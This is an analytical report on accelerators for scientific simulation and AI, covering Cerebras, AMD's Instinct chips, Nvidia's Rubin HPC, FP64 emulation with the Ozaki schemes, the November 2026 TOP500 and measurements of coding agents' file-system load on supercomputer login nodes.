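A year later, at SC20, Rocki and colleagues, from Cerebras and the US National Energy Technology Laboratory, presented a simulation result for the same machine. Their program performs a core step of fluid dynamics. It divides space into a mesh of points, and the equation for each point involves only that point and its six nearest neighbours. It then solves the resulting very large system of linear equations with a method called BiCGStab, which repeatedly improves an approximate answer.

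On the CS-1, each core held a column of 1,536 points and exchanged data with the cores beside it. One round on a mesh of 548 million points took 28.1 microseconds. The machine ran at 0.86 petaflops, about a third of its peak, which is a very high share for this type of problem. Joule, the laboratory's supercomputer, took about 6 milliseconds per round on 16,384 Intel CPU cores, 214 times as long, even though its mesh had fewer than half as many points. More cores would probably not have helped much, because Joule stopped getting faster beyond about 8,000 cores on a smaller mesh.

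Joule used 64-bit arithmetic, however, while the CS-1 used 16-bit for 40 of the 44 operations at each point and 32-bit for the rest. In a separate test on equations from a real flow simulation, the answer stopped improving after about seven rounds with the CS-1's mix of formats, leaving a mismatch of around 1%, but kept improving with 32-bit arithmetic alone. Rocki and colleagues had not yet checked whether 1% was good enough for the full simulation.

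Using 16-bit instead of 64-bit numbers explains only a small part of the speedup, since the Joule cores' 64-bit peak was about 40% of the CS-1's 16-bit peak. The speedup came mainly from moving data faster. Several times in each round, the program must add up one number from every core and send the total back to all of them, which the wafer did in under 1.5 microseconds. But this speed is available only if the whole problem fits in the wafer's memory, and this mesh already filled 31 of each core's 48 kilobytes.

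Cerebras therefore had a good case that a chip for neural networks could also run simulations, at least for compact problems that tolerate low precision. Researchers are still working on this, for example in *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026).

### Andromeda and Cerebras-GPT

The second-generation wafer has 850,000 cores with 48 kilobytes of memory each (*Massively scalable stencil algorithm* (2022)), or about 40 gigabytes in total. That was far too little for the language models of the time, so Cerebras stored the weights in a separate memory unit and streamed them onto the wafer one layer at a time. Although the weights have to come from outside the wafer, each wafer can process a whole layer by itself, so developers don't have to split a model across many chips, which is a difficult part of training on GPUs.

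At SC22 Cerebras announced Andromeda, a cluster of 16 such machines, and advertised it as having more than an exaflop of AI computing power. This figure assumes sparse arithmetic, in which the cores skip every multiplication by zero. The dense peak, with nothing skipped, is about 120 petaflops in 16-bit formats, so a job would reach an exaflop only if roughly 88% of its multiplications involved a zero. That dense peak is about the same as that of 120 H100s and slightly higher than that of the 800 V100s that Microsoft had offered for rent at SC19.

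In March 2023 Cerebras released Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven open language models trained on Andromeda, with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. Cerebras used DeepMind's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter for all of them. Training the largest took about 2 × 10^22 operations, which Andromeda could do in five days at 40% of its dense peak. The models gave researchers a useful, consistent set of sizes to compare, but they were tiny by the standards of the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month, took about a thousand times as much compute as the largest Cerebras-GPT model.

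Cerebras later built larger clusters, called Condor Galaxy, with G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. Cerebras lists a 4-exaflop installation in 2023, again by its own way of counting. That November, a G42 company released Jais 30B, an Arabic language model.

The wafer turned out to have a more obvious use in running models. Memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate an answer, as with the H200. Tom's Hardware lists the first wafer, from 2019, at 9 petabytes per second, almost 1,900 times the H200's memory speed. In August 2024 Cerebras started a service that ran Llama 3.1 70B at about 450 tokens per second for a single user, with the weights spread over four wafers. An H200 can run at most about 69 decoding steps per second on a model of that size, even with the weights at half the precision. In Thakur's September 2025 talk, Argonne listed the CS-3, the third-generation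 machine, among its systems for running models.

In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity, delivered in stages through 2028, to get fast responses from its models. The deal made Cerebras a supplier to a leading AI developer, but for running models rather than training them. Cerebras's announcements at SC19 and SC22 had not clearly pointed to that outcome, although the memory speed in its 2019 specifications was the reason for it.

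### AMD's accelerators for national laboratories

AMD launched the MI100 at SC20 and called it the world's fastest HPC accelerator and the first to pass 10 teraflops in FP64. AMD (2020) compared the MI100's 11.5 teraflops with 9.7 for Nvidia's A100, but left out the A100's tensor cores, which reach 19.5. The MI100 was well behind for AI, with 185 teraflops in FP16 against the A100's 312. The same press release mentions OpenAI, but only because AMD supplied most of the CPU power in the computing environment Microsoft had built for it, which used Nvidia GPUs.

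AMD announced the MI250X on 8 November 2021, a week before SC21, where Hewlett Packard Enterprise displayed a server blade with the chip (Cutress, 2021, *AMD’s Instinct MI250X*). The MI250X has two large GPU dies in one package, which software treats as two separate GPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each. AMD (2021) promised 4.9 times the A100's FP64 performance. The FP16 advantage was only 1.2 times, and an AI developer had to program two GPUs to get it.

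The MI300A followed in December 2023. It has 24 CPU cores and six GPU dies in one package, all sharing 128 gigabytes of HBM. In most accelerated machines, the CPU and GPU have separate memories, and programs spend time copying data between them. On the MI300A, both processors can work on the same data without copying it, so scientists can move an old simulation code to the GPU piece by piece.

These are the peaks in teraflops from AMD's and Nvidia's specifications, using each chip's fastest circuits and without sparsity:

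| Accelerator | FP64 | FP16 | FP16 ÷ FP64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AMD MI100 (2020) | 11.5 | 185 | 16 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| AMD MI250X (2021) | 95.7 | 383 | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| AMD MI300A (2023) | 122.6 | 981 | 8 |

The MI250X was the most lopsided of them. AMD built it for Frontier, which took first place on the TOP500 in May 2022. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, overtook Frontier at SC24 with 1.742 exaflops from 44,544 MI300As. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, reports that El Capitan lost first place in June 2026 to LineShine, a Chinese machine that is 21.5% faster and has no GPUs.

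El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, but its peak FP16 performance equals that of about 44,000 H100s. xAI's Colossus already had more than twice that capacity when El Capitan took first place.

### From the laboratories to AI companies

The best-known language model trained on a laboratory supercomputer with AMD GPUs is probably OLMo 7B, which the Allen Institute for AI released in February 2024. The institute trained one copy on MI250X GPUs in LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer that AMD had promoted at SC20, and another on Nvidia A100s. The two performed almost identically, so AMD's hardware could train a respectable language model in a run about as large as AuroraGPT's.

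The MI300X, a close relative of the MI300A, was AMD's breakthrough with large AI companies. AMD replaced the three CPU dies with two more GPU dies and raised the memory to 192 gigabytes, which gave the chip a third more AI performance. It launched both chips in December 2023 at its own event in San Jose. Microsoft and Meta bought the MI300X, largely to run finished models.

Laboratory contracts very likely helped AMD get that far. From 2017 the US Department of Energy paid AMD and five other companies for exascale research, and Frontier gave AMD a reason to develop multi-die GPUs and software for them. But commercial results came slowly. AMD sold a little over $5 billion of data-centre GPUs in 2024, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $115 billion over roughly the same period. OpenAI's first very large order, for six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, came in October 2025, more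 than three years after Frontier reached the top of the TOP500. By then AMD was preparing separate chips for the two markets, the MI430X for HPC and the MI455X for AI.

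## SC26: Nvidia's Rubin HPC and AMD's MI430X

Nvidia and AMD each promoted a GPU for scientific simulation at SC26 in Chicago. *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* (Amir, 2026) reports that customers can't buy the MI430X until 2027. Nvidia's Rubin HPC is due in 2028. Each company had already launched a much faster chip for AI at another event earlier in the year.

### Rubin HPC and idle cores

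Nvidia announced Rubin HPC on 16 November 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* that the chip will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, at least 74% more than the 28,672 in the ordinary Rubin GPU. Peddie (2026) points out in *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* that Nvidia has not yet disclosed the chip's memory, FP64 speed, power draw or price.

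The core count alone is a poor guide to how fast the chip will run simulations. According to TechSpot, climate, engineering and genomics programs usually pull a few scattered values from a huge dataset, do a short calculation and start again, so the cores spend most of their time waiting for data.

A rough sum for the ordinary Rubin GPU gives an idea of how bad this can get. Suppose a program multiplies a sparse matrix, one that consists mostly of zeros, by a list of numbers. It stores only the non-zero entries. For each of them it reads an 8-byte value and a 4-byte index for the column, then does one multiplication and one addition. Rubin's memory delivers 22 terabytes per second, so the speed is at most

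22 × 10^12 bytes per second ÷ 12 bytes × 2 operations ≈ 3.7 teraflops.

That is 11% of the chip's native FP64 peak of 33 teraflops, and it assumes that the list of numbers is already on the chip. If the program has to fetch them from scattered places in memory, a GPU typically reads 32 bytes to get each 8-byte number. Each entry then takes 44 bytes, and the speed drops to 1 teraflop, or 3% of the peak. Real machines do no better. LineShine, the Chinese computer at the top of the TOP500, scored 2.198 exaflops on that list's test but 22 petaflops, 1% as much, on the HPCG benchmark, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

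More cores would do nothing for a program like this. Nvidia therefore promises a "balanced design", in which data movement grows along with computing speed. To keep Rubin's present ratio of memory speed to cores, Rubin HPC would need about 38 terabytes per second. Nvidia also plans special hardware, which it calls sparse data acceleration, for sparse matrices, sorting and stencil computations, which update each point of a mesh from its neighbours. It has not explained how the hardware works. If it fetched only the 8 bytes that the program wants, the cost in the example would fall from 44 bytes to 20, and the speed would more than double with the same memory. (This is unrelated to the sparsity in Nvidia's AI figures.)

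Most of what customers could use immediately was software. Nvidia claims that one of its new libraries cuts the time for an analysis of black-hole observations from a month to eight minutes.

### The MI430X

AMD published much more about its chip. The MI430X has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, with a bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes per second. *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026) reports peak speeds of 288 teraflops in native FP64 and 9.2 petaflops in FP4. Each node has four of these GPUs, each linked directly to the other three. This layout suits simulations in which neighbouring regions exchange many small messages.

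AMD projects that the MI430X will run four scientific benchmarks 3.96 to 5.57 times as fast as the MI300A, the chip in El Capitan. AMD measured the MI300A's performance but based the MI430X figures on engineering models and preliminary targets. It expects the MI430X to reach about 66% of its peak, or 190 teraflops per GPU, on the TOP500's test. El Capitan's current score of 1.809 exaflops works out to 41 teraflops per MI300A, so the gain would be about 4.7-fold, in the middle of AMD's range. The projection is therefore believable, but large machines can fall short of such ratios, as Aurora did.

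A chip can have two different FP64 peaks, one for its vector units and one for its matrix units. Vector units multiply numbers pair by pair. Matrix units multiply small blocks of numbers at once and use each number several times, which makes them faster, but only for programs that multiply dense matrices. In his notes on Rubin, Lockwood lists the 33 teraflops as a vector figure and gives no native matrix figure. In a June press release, Nvidia promises 5 petaflops of native FP64 from a rack of 144 Rubin GPUs (NVIDIA, 2026). That is about 35 teraflops each, which agrees with Lockwood's number after rounding. Rubin's other FP64 figure, 200 teraflops, is for emulated matrix multiplication.

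AMD does not specify whether its published figure of 288 teraflops for the MI430X is a vector or matrix peak. The MI300A peaks at 61.3 teraflops on its vector units and 122.6 on its matrix units, and El Capitan's score is 66% of the vector peak. AMD's projection for the MI430X is also 66% of 288 teraflops, so 288 is probably the vector peak. If it is the matrix peak and the vector peak is half as high, the MI430X would still be more than four times as fast as Rubin in native vector FP64.

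### How the vendors divide their chips

AMD's AI chip of the same generation is the MI455X. It has the same 432 gigabytes of HBM4 and reaches up to 40 petaflops in FP4, according to *AMD Unleashes Instinct MI455X GPU, A 320 Billion Transistor Behemoth* (Mujtaba, 2026). Nvidia advertises 50 petaflops for Rubin for inference and 35 for training. Lockwood assumes the higher number relies on sparsity, so the table uses the lower one.

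| GPU | Memory | Native FP64 (teraflops) | FP4 (petaflops) | FP4 ÷ FP64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AMD MI430X | 432 GB | 288 (type not specified) | 9.2 | 32 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | not published with the launch | 40 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 33 (vector) | 35 | 1,060 |

A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. FP64 has 53 significant bits and FP4 has 2, so an FP64 multiplier needs about 700 times the area. Wiring, adders and memory on the chip narrow that gap a good deal. Compared with the MI455X, AMD's MI430X gives up about 31 petaflops of FP4 and gains at most 288 teraflops of FP64, or about 107 FP4 operations lost for every FP64 operation gained.

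Nvidia, by contrast, reduced native FP64 performance in Rubin while increasing performance at lower precision. The H100 of 2022 could do 67 teraflops in FP64 on its matrix units, twice Rubin's native figure, but Rubin is more than eight times as fast in FP8. Rubin HPC may restore some of the lost FP64 hardware, though Nvidia hasn't said whether it will.

This split makes it easier to judge what an order means for AI. When laboratories and AI companies bought the same GPU, a large scientific order at least showed that a good training chip was in production. Now a laboratory that installs 10,000 MI430Xs gets only as much peak FP4 performance as about 2,600 Rubins would provide.

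### Emulated FP64 and the Ozaki scheme

Nvidia can afford so little native FP64 partly because software can assemble FP64 results from low-precision arithmetic. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. It works like long multiplication at school. Someone who can only multiply single digits can still work out 47 × 36 by splitting it into four small products:

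(4 × 3) × 100 + (4 × 6) × 10 + (7 × 3) × 10 + (7 × 6) = 1,200 + 240 + 210 + 42 = 1,692

For two matrices of FP64 numbers, the program goes through these steps:

1. It scales the numbers in each row of the first matrix, and in each column of the second, by the largest number there. This turns them into whole numbers of a fixed length.
2. It cuts each whole number into short pieces. A 53-bit number gives eight pieces of up to 7 bits.
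3. The low-precision matrix units multiply the pieces of one matrix by the pieces of the other. The pieces are short enough for the hardware to do this without rounding.
4. The program shifts each result to its proper place, as with the zeros in 1,200 and 240, and adds everything up in higher precision.

Multiplying eight pieces on each side takes 64 matrix multiplications. The program can leave out 28 of them because they affect only digits beyond the precision of FP64, so 36 remain. Leaving out more saves time but reduces accuracy. Without the last product, the example above comes to 1,650, which is 2.5% too low.

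A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead of pieces. The number 47 leaves remainders of 3, 8 and 13 when divided by 11, 13 and 17, and 36 leaves 3, 10 and 2. Multiplying the matching remainders and dividing by 11, 13 and 17 again leaves 9, 2 and 9. The only number below 11 × 13 × 17 = 2,431 with those three remainders is 1,692, which is 47 × 36. This takes three small multiplications instead of four, and the advantage grows as the numbers get longer. With 8-bit whole numbers, FP64 accuracy takes about 15 remainders, and so about 15 matrix multiplications instead of 36.

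Rubin is slow at 8-bit integer arithmetic, though. Lockwood lists 250 trillion operations per second, which would give about 17 teraflops of emulated FP64, less than the native units provide. To reach 200 teraflops, Nvidia presumably uses FP8, with about 80 FP8 operations for each FP64 operation. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the computing centre at RIKEN in Japan, has argued for this combination of Ozaki II and FP8. ServerNews' *FP64 — это не Святой Грааль* (2026) summarises his case that native FP64 hardware is not the best way to run certain 64-bit workloads on Nvidia's new chips. RIKEN is an Nvidia customer.

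### AMD's objection

At SC26, AMD criticized FP64 emulation, saying that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10% of HPC workloads and triple memory use (Kampman, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*, 2026). Joseph George, AMD's head of AI and supercomputing, had said in June that the company would not give up FP64 in the near term (TechNews, *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略*, 2026).

The memory claim is easy to reproduce. Ozaki II adds 15 one-byte remainders to the original 8 bytes of each number, which brings the total to 23 bytes, nearly three times as much. A program can process its matrices in blocks and keep remainders for only one block at a time, so tripling is closer to a worst case.

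The 10% is AMD's own figure and harder to check, but the reason behind it is sound. When a program multiplies two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, it uses each number 10,000 times, so the work of splitting it hardly matters. The sparse calculation above uses each matrix entry only once, so splitting the entries would take longer than doing the multiplication.

That argument helps AMD less than it might seem, because memory bandwidth also limits native FP64 units. On the same sparse calculation, at 12 bytes per entry, the MI430X would reach 3.9 teraflops, about 1.3% of its peak and only 6% faster than Rubin. AMD's extra hardware helps programs that do a lot of arithmetic on each number but can't arrange it as large matrix products. Neither company has published a convincing estimate of how common those programs are.

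The Ozaki scheme can also lose accuracy because it scales each row by its largest number. A row that contains both a trillion and a millionth spans 18 decimal places, but FP64 precision covers about 16, so the small number loses its digits. Native FP64 avoids this by storing each number with its own scale. The program can compensate by adding more pieces, but this requires more multiplications. Nvidia engineers have developed software that checks the spread of the numbers beforehand and switches to native FP64 if necessary.

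Nvidia doesn't appear to have answered AMD's SC26 figures directly. Its June press release advertised native FP64 for "simulations that need the highest accuracy", so it was not offering emulation as a complete replacement. In 2025 the emulation method's Japanese developers measured 1.4 times the speed of native FP64 on a GH200 with large matrices, and Nvidia engineers reported up to 2.3 times on a Blackwell system. Both teams had a stake in the result, and they timed only matrix multiplication. On Rubin, emulated FP64 is listed at 200 teraflops and native at 33, a ratio of about six. At that ratio, a program that spends half its time on matrix multiplication would finish in 58% of its original time, and one that spends a tenth would still need 92%.

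### Where Nvidia and AMD launched their training chips

Nvidia had introduced the H200 at SC23, but the main training chips that Nvidia and AMD launched from 2024 to 2026 first appeared elsewhere. Nvidia launched Blackwell at GTC in March 2024, and Huang presented the Rubin platform at the CES electronics show in January 2026. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI among the laboratories looking to Rubin to train larger models. Nvidia claimed that Rubin could train mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell.

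AMD launched the MI455X and MI430X on 23 July 2026 at Advancing AI, its own event in San Francisco. SiliconANGLE's *AMD debuts next-generation AI infrastructure for frontier models* (2026) describes the MI455X as designed for training and high-volume use of AI models, and the MI430X for HPC and "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems that governments want under national control.

The important numbers were public well before SC26. Huang gave the speed of a Rubin rack at GTC in March 2025, and Lockwood's notes put it at 1.2 exaflops in FP8 for 72 GPUs, equivalent to about 600 H100s. Multiplying that by an estimate of how many racks Nvidia would ship gives a forecast of training capacity. Nvidia's SC26 announcements would have changed the forecast very little, since Rubin HPC is two years away and meant for other work.

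### The November 2026 TOP500

The main new American machine on the TOP500 was Lux, which entered at number 14. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with AMD's CPUs and MI355X GPUs. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) describes it as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the US Department of Energy. Researchers will use Lux for AI work on subjects including fusion power, materials and weather. The MI355X is one of AMD's AI chips, so the department chose AI speed over FP64 for this machine.

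Otherwise the list barely changed. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, and the top ten were the same as in June. The highest newcomer was a South Korean machine at number 12. 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that it uses the GH200, the module Buck had promoted at SC23. The combined score of all 500 systems rose 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflops.

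Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low turnover to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. The TOP500's organisers also think growth has moved to "AI factories". If 50 teraflops is a reasonable TOP500 score for one H100, about 400,000 H100s would match the list's combined score. Epoch AI puts the world's installed AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, nearly 40 times as many. The comparison is loose because it sets an FP64 score against a measure of 8-bit speed, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

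### AI agents on scientific machines

Nvidia's case for Rubin HPC depends on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running programs themselves. The company argues that agents can propose far more materials, molecules and designs than people can, and that scientists will want to simulate each candidate before they build anything. Wider use of agents would therefore increase demand for simulation hardware.

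Lockwood counted at least nine sessions about agents in SC26's main programme, and the ones he attended were quite full. Scientists had, on their own initiative, started running coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on shared supercomputers, which caught many computing centres unprepared.

One talk presented measurements by a Harvard team. Five times a second, the researchers recorded which programs were running on login nodes, the shared computers through which users reach a supercomputer. They separated programs started by agents from those started by people. Agents called file utilities 49 times as often as people did, walked through whole directory trees 7.9 times as often and searched all the files in a directory and its subdirectories 5.9 times as often. Lockwood attributes this to the models having learned from developers' work on laptops and from practice in isolated virtual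 machines, where nobody else is waiting for the disk, whereas thousands of users may share one file system on a supercomputer.

These measurements cover login nodes, where users prepare their work, and not the compute nodes that run the simulations. They support the first half of Nvidia's argument, that agents are using these machines heavily. The second half, that agents will also start enough simulations to justify a special GPU in 2028, is still a forecast by Nvidia, which plans to sell that GPU.
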